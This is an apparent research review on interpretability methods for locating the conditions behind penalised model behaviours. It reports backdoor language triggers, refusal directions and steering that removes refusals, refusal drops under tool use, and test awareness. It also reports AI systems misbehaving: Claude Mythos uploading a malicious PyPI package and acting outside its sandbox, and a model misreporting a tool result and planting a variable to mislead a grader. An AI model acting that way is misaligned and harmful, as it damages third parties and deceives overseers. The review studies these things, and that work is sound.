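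In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) first varied the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. The original phrase worked 98.9% of the time, four other orders of its three words worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 69.8% of the time. But when they scrambled the nine tokens that make up the words, only 12% of prompts favoured French, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. The condition is therefore three intact words in almost any order, which is broader than a test of the exact phrase alone would have shown.

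They then used activation patching to trace the signal:

1. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine the trigger words at the last position. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
2. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers.
3. The MLP in the last layer turns it into a preference for French words. Restoring only this MLP's output recovers about 62% of the effect.

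The 62% corresponds to patching only the carrier's activity in the worked example. The complementary test would restore the signal in the middle layers while holding the last MLP at its neutral activity.

Kulumba and colleagues also found that corrupting the last position at any single layer stopped the trigger from working. This is almost inevitable near the output, because the model predicts the next token from that position. The result is more informative in the middle layers, where later attention heads could in principle have attended to the trigger words again.

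A probe trained to distinguish French from English classed the residual stream as English between layers 17 and 26, even though the trigger signal was present and the model needed it. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the usual direction for French, but concede that this direction is poorly defined in those layers. Either way, a probe for the behaviour may miss the condition, because the model can represent "the trigger is present" long before it represents "write French".

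Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders to look for the trigger directly. They compared prompts containing the trigger with ordinary text and with translation requests, to rule out features that represented only French or translation. Many features identified the trigger almost perfectly, but some of these had no influence on the output. One attention feature separated prompts with the trigger from those without it and made no errors, yet steering with it produced French only 1% of the time, and ablating it had no effect.

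Features from the residual stream at layer 15 did much better. Adding one on neutral prompts produced French 89% of the time, and ablating a set of them cut French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Getting effects from both adding and ablating features is strong evidence, although the results come from the best of many autoencoders and the two interventions did not use the same features.

Ablating the German trigger's features cut German output from 92% to zero, but steering with one of them at the same layer produced essentially no German on neutral prompts. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of German in the training data. However, a feature from an autoencoder they trained on text without triggers made the model write German on 93% of neutral prompts. Since the model could write German without the trigger, a more likely explanation is that the trigger needs several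 features at once or that steering added the wrong part of the signal.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the triggers use circuits the model already had. They identified the heads involved in the trigger by comparing the real Latin phrases with fake ones with the same number of tokens, and the heads involved in choosing a language by comparing French or German passages with English ones. The two lists of ten heads had three to six heads in common, when chance would give less than one.

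Both comparisons measured how likely the model was to continue in the target language, so heads that help write French would appear on both lists whatever had activated them. The three shared heads that Lasnier and colleagues single out for French in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30 of 32, close to the output. So the overlap is good evidence that the trigger and ordinary French text use some of the same components to produce French, but not that the same components detect them. Ablating the shared heads damaged the model's German but had no clear effect on its French in the two larger models, so other components must be able to replace them for French.

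If a penalised behaviour works similarly, a trigger may activate a carrier that the model also uses for legitimate purposes. Removing the carrier would then do more damage than blocking the trigger's signal to it.

### What kind of harm leads to refusal

The condition for refusing is less clear-cut than the presence of a Latin phrase. Models refuse harmful requests, but "harmful" could mean that the topic is dangerous, the user has bad intentions, or the act is wrong in some broader sense. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tried to separate harm from wider moral content in OLMo-3-7B.

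Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of similarly worded requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. He patched activations from one request into the other, restricting the patch to a growing set of directions that represent moral content. Two internal readouts measured how far the patch moved the model towards refusing and towards judging the request wrong. Each percentage below is a share of the unrestricted patch's effect.

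| What the patch included | Change in moral judgement | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 moral direction | 5% | 3% |
| 3 moral directions | 46% | 27% |
| 8 moral directions | 59% | 22% |
| 16 moral directions | 66% | 24% |
| The harm direction alone | – | 33% |

Adding more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on harm rather than on moral content in general. The plateau appeared in both the original pairs and a later set, but the confidence interval for a summary comparison of the two readouts ran from $-0.07$ to 0.39. This includes zero, so the difference is not firmly established.

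A larger problem is that the harm direction transferred only a third of the difference between the paired requests, compared with 84% in the worked example. Most of what makes OLMo more inclined to refuse one request than the other remains unidentified. The measurements are also internal readouts rather than refusals, and the result is hard to check against behaviour because OLMo refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a separate test of intent.

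The pattern did not hold in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions transferred 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while harm alone transferred 59%. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to depend on broader moral content. Results for Qwen2.5-7B, based on 19 pairs, were inconclusive.

An earlier experiment found that steering Llama along the harm direction reversed 23% of its judgements about requests, but this result failed to reproduce. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the experiment with pushes of matched size and random directions as a control, the harm direction reversed none of the judgements and moved the answers towards "safe". The claim that this direction can change a model's judgements now rests on the result for Qwen2.5-14B, where steering reversed 33%. The failure doesn't affect the patching results for Llama.

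The choice of layer to patch can also affect the result. At layer 16 of Llama, patching in harmful content increased the refusal readout, but patching it out had no effect. In earlier layers, patching it out lowered the readout. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that Llama's refusal is already determined by layer 16. A researcher who tested only that layer might have wrongly concluded that harmful content could cause a refusal but was not needed for one.

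The condition may arise after the prompt, during the model's reasoning. When Reblitz-Richardson started GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning with an argument that the request was harmful, the model refused all seven harmless requests. When the reasoning started with an argument that the request was legitimate, the model complied with six of ten harmful requests, and with five in a repeat. Matched prompts alone may therefore miss part of the condition in a model that reasons before answering, and researchers would also have to patch activations during the reasoning.

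Narrowing the search to a single component makes the effects much smaller. Frank swapped the activations of individual attention heads between sensitive prompts and matched harmless ones. For the best candidate gate in Qwen3-8B, putting the harmless activation into the sensitive prompt closed 1.1% of the gap between the two prompts, and the reverse swap reproduced 0.3% of it. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 8.5% and 1.3%. The Qwen result is well beyond chance, and knocking out the head weakened five of the six later heads that Frank tested. This is partial evidence for a chain from detection to refusal. But the condition clearly has other ways to reach the output, because in Phi-4-mini, ablating the candidate gate left all 30 refusals in place, while ablating 26 heads across several layers reduced them to 18.

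### Refusal in tool use

The same harmful request can also get a different response when the model is able to act on it. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models the same harmful tasks in several settings. In one, the model simply answered in text. Another added a system prompt that encouraged tool use but supplied no tools. A third made the tools visible but told the model to answer in prose, and the last told it to use them. These are the refusal rates for half of the models:

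| Model | Conversation | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Across all eight models, refusals fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points from the first setting to the last. The agent prompt had little effect by itself, so the decline seems to depend on having tools and being told to use them. Changing the setting in stages is better than comparing only a conversation with a tool call because it shows the prompt's effect separately. Rodríguez and colleagues also used three wordings for each setting, which makes it less likely that a single phrase caused the decline.

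However, the scoring method changed at the same point as the refusal rates. A language model judged the replies in the two settings without tools. Once tools were visible, a program checked for calls to the functions the harmful task required. The program might miss a model that helped in prose, or count a harmless call as compliance. Using both methods in every setting would show how much of the decline in refusals comes from the scoring.

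The models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones when they had tools. A harm direction taken from conversations separated the two with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91 on tool prompts. Rodríguez and colleagues also compared prompts with similar projections on a harm direction and found that models with tools needed a higher projection before they refused. They conclude that tools change how perceived harm leads to refusal (the gate, in this report's terms), not how well the model perceives harm (the detector).

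This is plausible, but projections may not be comparable between the two settings. Tools shifted the activations along the harm direction about as much as along random directions. Such a general shift could move the apparent threshold without changing the gate. The harm directions from the two settings also had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.71, so part of the detector may have changed too.

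Rodríguez and colleagues found neurons that contributed more to the harm signal in one setting than in the other. In all seven models that were not mixtures of experts, ablating one setting's neurons weakened the harm signal in that setting more than ablating the other setting's neurons did. But they did not measure the effect on refusals. To show that the presence of tools is the condition, researchers would need to find a variable that represents it, patch that variable between settings while keeping the request unchanged, and check whether refusals change with it.

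### Correlated wording, combined conditions and untested contexts

Matched prompts can still differ in unintended ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similar problem in training data. A few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, but most of the apparent recovery came from a difference in response length. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

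For the false test reports, researchers should vary the wording separately from whether anyone will review the work. Some prompts should say in new words that nobody will review it, and others should keep the suspect words but make clear that somebody will. If the false reports still appear in the second group, the condition that triggers them is different from the one the researchers suspected, as happened with the opposite-meaning prompt about unexpected characters.

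A behaviour may also need several conditions at once, which causes the same problem as a neuron that needs two heads. Suppose the assistant makes false reports 40% of the time when nobody will review the work and the deadline is tight, 3% of the time when only one of these is true, and 2% of the time when neither is. Patching "no review" into neutral prompts would raise the rate only from 2% to 3%, a transferred share of 1/38, or about 3%. Patching it out of the triggering prompts would lower the rate from 40% to 3%.

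The models trained on Hitler's biography are a real example of two conditions combining. All the results above came from prompts that also asked for the unusual answer format used in the training data. Without that format, Dubiński and colleagues saw no unusual behaviour. An auditor who tried only the system prompts, or only the format, could easily have missed the persona.

The hardest conditions to find are those that nobody thinks to test. If a model gives no misaligned answers in 2,400 attempts, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 0.12%, but only for prompts like those in the test. If none of those prompts asked for a Python string, the limit doesn't apply when a user asks for one. Collecting more answers to the same prompts would lower the limit but wouldn't extend it to other kinds of prompt. Even a broad test may miss misaligned answers that the model gives only when it believes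 nobody is testing it.

Examining a model's activations could reveal the condition that triggers a behaviour without anyone having to guess it, but only if the tool preserves the relevant signal. Antoun and colleagues simulated an auditor who does not know the trigger by training sparse autoencoders on text that never contained it. At layer 15, two of these autoencoders had features that could switch the model to French or German. But replacing the model's activations with those autoencoders' reconstructions reduced the trigger's success rate to 16% for French and zero for German, because much of the signal had been lost. Reconstructions at layer 26 preserved more of it, and ablating features there cut triggered French from 75% to 39%. An auditor should therefore check whether the behaviour survives reconstruction before using an autoencoder to search for its condition. This check requires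 at least one prompt that triggers the behaviour.

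## What has been found inside released models

The Gaperon experiments were easier to interpret because the researchers knew what the triggers were. For most released models, developers rarely publish details of the behaviours they penalise. Without those details, researchers have to judge an explanation by whether different methods give consistent results and whether interventions have the predicted effects.

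### Political censorship in Chinese models

Chinese models are a good starting point because many have public weights, and political censorship is easy to recognise in their answers. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, audited DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles that the Chinese authorities have censored, and asked R1 in Mandarin to comment on each.

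Twelve topics got no answer. For another 72 of the 646 (11.1%), the reasoning contained words from the topic but the answer contained none. (Qiu and colleagues describe the 11.1% as a share of non-empty replies, but that share would be 11.4%.) These off-topic answers were most common for the legal system, politics and history, and there were none for technology or the environment.

R1 could therefore write about these topics, but something kept them out of its answers. The audit compared only texts, so it can't identify the cause. Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's online service, which blocked four prompts with the error message "Content Exists Risk". That looks like a filter outside the model, which could also have replaced some of the off-topic answers. Running the same prompts on a private copy of R1 would show whether the topics were kept out by such a filter or by the model itself.

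None of the 20 control topics, such as global warming, produced an off-topic answer. But if their true rate were also 11.1%, a sample of 20 would still contain no off-topic answers about 9% of the time. Also, only the prompts for the sensitive topics mentioned China.

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, looked for censorship in activations. They began with eight chat models, including Qwen and Yi models from China, and gave each prompt $x$ a refusal score:

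$$\mathrm{refusal}(x)=\sum_s p(s\mid x)\,f(s).$$

Here $s$ is a possible opening of the reply, $p(s\mid x)$ is its probability given the prompt $x$, and $f(s)$ runs from 1 for a clear refusal to $-1$ for clear compliance. Using openings of several tokens avoids mistaking "I'm happy to help" for a refusal because it starts with "I". Cyberey and Evans averaged the activations of refused and accepted prompts separately, weighted by these scores, and took the difference between the two averages as the refusal direction. The zero point on this direction is the average for prompts where the model wavers.

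Steering first removes a prompt's own component along the direction, then adds $\lambda k$ times the direction, where $k$ is roughly the component of a fully refused prompt. Suppose $k=10$, and two prompts have components of 8 and $-3$. With $\lambda=-1$, both end at $-10$. The intervention therefore sets the gate to the same position for every prompt, regardless of the detector's output.

With $\lambda=-1$, the average probability of refusing harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 94% to 2% in Gemma-7B and from 94% to 16% in Qwen-7B. With $\lambda=1$, Qwen2.5-7B refused nearly all of a set of harmless instructions, which it had almost always answered before. The direction came from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, so these results are about safety refusals and don't show that political censorship uses the same direction.

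The second half of the study examines behaviour closer to political censorship, in smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, meaning it trained them on text R1 had written. On some sensitive topics, these models skip their reasoning entirely. Cyberey and Evans call this "thought suppression". They found a separate direction for it, and subtracting that direction removed the censorship.

Censorship may occur at different points in different models. In Qiu and colleagues' audit, R1 reasoned about the topic and then left it out of the answer, while the distilled models never started reasoning. The distilled models may have learned to censor by imitating R1, without being penalised themselves.

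The skipped-reasoning direction is good evidence of something that controls whether the model reasons, but it could represent the sensitive topic, the decision to skip reasoning, or both. Finding the direction also doesn't show which heads and neurons write to it. One way to look for them would be to patch activations between similar questions about a protest in China and a protest elsewhere, provided the model reasons about only one of them.

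### Natural language autoencoders

Both studies started with a guess about what to look for. The natural language autoencoders that AI agents used to audit a model with a hidden objective don't require one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build them from two copies of the model under examination:

1. The *verbaliser* receives an activation $h$ in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a short explanation $z$.
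2. The *reconstructor* reads only the explanation and produces a vector $R(z)$. This copy keeps just the layers up to the one that $h$ came from, plus a final linear step.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary supervised training.

Both aim to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2.$$

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if its reconstruction is perfect. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. The unexplained 20–40% of the variance could include information about a rare penalised behaviour, as it could with sparse autoencoders.

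This objective doesn't require explanations to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers began producing garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. This keeps the explanations readable, but it probably also makes them sound like thoughts whatever the activation contains.

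Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely reduced reconstruction quality, so the verbaliser doesn't seem to rely on a hidden code. Deleting a true claim about the text from an explanation hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify single claims.

Other tools provided a more direct check of the explanations. In one test, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 used it and reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later used that answer. An attribution graph supported this, with a feature for numbers ending in 91 outcompeting one for numbers ending in 92. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente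 and colleagues interpret this as the model registering the mismatch, not planning to deceive.

The researchers can also test whether editing an explanation changes the model's behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt containing code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward appeared in the explanations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector.

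This is evidence that the model uses its representation of the reward when it chooses a number. However, small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and it did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, and the penalised behaviour would then depend partly on whether the model thinks it is being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at recognising tests, which made it harder to know whether its good behaviour would last outside them. Researchers can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but the count may miss suspicions it doesn't write down.

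In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, the model chose not to blackmail the engineer. Its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the explanations of its activations described a "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure test awareness more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if the explanation of any one of them referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

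The 5% threshold is low for a measure that needs only one hit in 50 tokens. If explanations wrongly mentioned a test once in every 1,000 tokens, the method would flag 4.9% of responses. Two flagged sessions out of 50 are also consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Some of the ten evaluations may therefore be no different from ordinary use.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried to change how strongly the model suspected a test:

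- **Steering.** They added or subtracted a direction that represents being tested. The number of flagged responses rose and fell as expected.
- **More realistic prompts.** They had Claude rewrite test questions to look like ordinary requests. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The number of flagged responses fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

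The steering result is weaker than the result from rewritten prompts because steering puts the idea of a test into the activations that the verbaliser then reads. The explanations could therefore mention a test even if the model's own suspicion hadn't changed.

Under this method, recognising a well-known benchmark also counts as awareness. For example, one flagged explanation described a coding task as consistent with the format of SWE-bench. A model could recognise that format from its training data without treating the situation as a test of its conduct.

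These experiments make it plausible that Opus 4.6 represents being tested without writing about it, but they don't show that this changes its behaviour. To meet the previous section's standard for conditions, researchers would also have to lower the model's awareness of being tested, hold the request constant, and check whether it misbehaves more often than when they use random directions of the same size.

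### Claude's cybersecurity incidents

The same question arose outside the laboratory in 2026, when Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's September assessment covers four of these incidents. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

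Mythos repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. If it attacked because it believed this, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by rerunning the model from chosen points in the transcript with edited evidence. In reruns from the point where Mythos was about to commit to the upload, it wrote that the target might be real about 11% of the time, and evidence of a real system raised this to 88%. The share of reruns in which it acted outside its sandbox (the closed environment it was meant to stay in) stayed at about 45%.

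Two stronger changes did affect its actions. When a line in the tool's output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, Mythos never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminding it which systems were in scope worked well only if the reminder was recent:

| Model turns since the reminder | Reruns in which Mythos stopped |
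|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

What Mythos wrote about the simulation is therefore a poor guide to when it attacked. Its attacks depended more on how recently somebody had told it to stop. The edited transcripts still contained Mythos's own earlier steps, so these rates may not apply to runs that start from scratch.

Anthropic also has evidence that Mythos interpreted its surroundings in a biased way. When separate copies of Mythos saw each tool output in isolation, they judged 79% to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos clearly said so in only 1% of its actions. Context may not explain the whole gap, because the copies were also asked directly and Mythos was not. Answers to questions asked partway through the transcript are stronger evidence. Shortly after Mythos committed to the upload, it acknowledged possible real-world effects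 in about 88% of its answers. Hundreds of actions later, the rate was near zero, though it rose somewhat towards the end.

Evidence from activations played a smaller part. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders and the *template lens*, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. The results "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. In another incident, they weakly suggested that an unreleased research model had rationalised evidence in order to continue. Anthropic treats agreement between the two tools as meaningful, but still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most.

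Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 had gone further, reporting that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the company's tools also found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation in an earlier model, Mythos Preview. If these readings are right, the detector worked but did not prevent the behaviour, much as some jailbreaks reduce refusal while leaving the harmfulness signal high. But a feature for rule-breaking could also be active because the text describes breaking a rule. To show that the feature affects behaviour, an experimenter would have to strengthen it and see whether the model stops.

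The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in an exercise where it deliberately allowed internet access. Across 122 runs with several models, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 43 of the runs used Mythos 5 and that nine of those involved such actions.

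Newer models behave better in simulated tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is improved training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

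In every harmful case, the two newer models first stated that their environment was simulated, which was true. Awareness of a test could therefore discourage harmful behaviour in the blackmail scenario, because the model suspects that someone is judging its conduct, but encourage it in a hacking exercise, because the model thinks that nobody can get hurt. Researchers would need separate variables for "someone is evaluating this" and "the consequences are not real", and would have to steer each one to learn whether it makes the newer models more or less likely to behave harmfully.

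### A penalty on written reasoning

In one training transcript, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros (shorthand that expands into longer code). It used one anyway, and its script included a variable stating that it had used none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the explanations of its activations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, although nothing the model wrote mentioned this. The causal test of this kind of reasoning, the odd-number experiment, used a different model.

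A penalty on written reasoning could make unmentioned shortcuts more common. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 40 of every 100 tasks and mentions them in its reasoning in 30. After developers penalise the mentions, it takes shortcuts in 35 tasks and mentions them in 10. Mentioned shortcuts have fallen by two thirds, but the total has fallen by only an eighth, and unmentioned shortcuts have risen from 10 to 25.

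Such figures would describe text and actions, so they wouldn't locate a circuit. The same components might produce the shortcuts before and after the penalty, with training adding a gate on the words that describe them. Or training might favour different shortcuts that the model can take without planning them in writing, and these might use different components. To distinguish the two, researchers could derive a shortcut direction from the model before the penalty and ablate it in the later one. If the unmentioned shortcuts became rarer while honest work continued, the two versions would probably share some of the components that produce shortcuts. Patching activations at the point where the earlier model mentioned a shortcut might then locate the gate.

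### Why interpretability teams have changed priorities

Concern about written reasoning is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction. The team used to aim mainly to break models into understandable components and explain how these work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It has also begun to study model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

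Lindsey expects people to catch fewer problems by reading outputs as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also notes that investigations like those into the cybersecurity incidents are becoming more common, and these often depend on working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted or which part of the context influenced it.

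Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in December 2025.

This shift favours finding out when a model uses a penalised behaviour over finding where the model computes it. A natural language autoencoder can suggest that a model represents its situation as a possible test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show which part of the activation led to that explanation or what algorithm the model is running. It is also too slow to run on every token, because explaining one activation means generating about 500 tokens. Monitoring a whole training run would need something closer to a probe. The new methods are therefore more useful for forming hypotheses than for replacing ablation and patching.

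### What outsiders cannot check

Researchers outside a company need a model's weights to test these hypotheses by reading its activations, patching them or retraining the model. Without the weights, they can still vary the prompts, but a difference in answers could come from the model itself or from a filter around it, as in the DeepSeek audit.

Without an earlier checkpoint, outsiders can't tell what a penalty changed. Meta released both the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which made it possible to compare their partisanship. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for Mythos 5 unless Anthropic gives them access to earlier versions.

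Outsiders may be unable to confirm the cause of a behaviour, even with good internal evidence, because the training data is private. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker well before anything in the message pointed to it. Anthropic then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. An outsider with the same explanations could have guessed that such examples existed but could not have searched the training data for them.

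Even with full access to its models and training data, Anthropic searched for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Such reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on. Adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced it in a separate test.

Anthropic has made some outside checks possible. It published the full transcript of the PyPI incident and gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to further transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also released their code and trained autoencoders for open models, so anyone can test the method. But outsiders can't check what the company reports about Mythos 5's internal state by running an autoencoder on the PyPI transcript, because that requires the model's activations,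 which they don't have.
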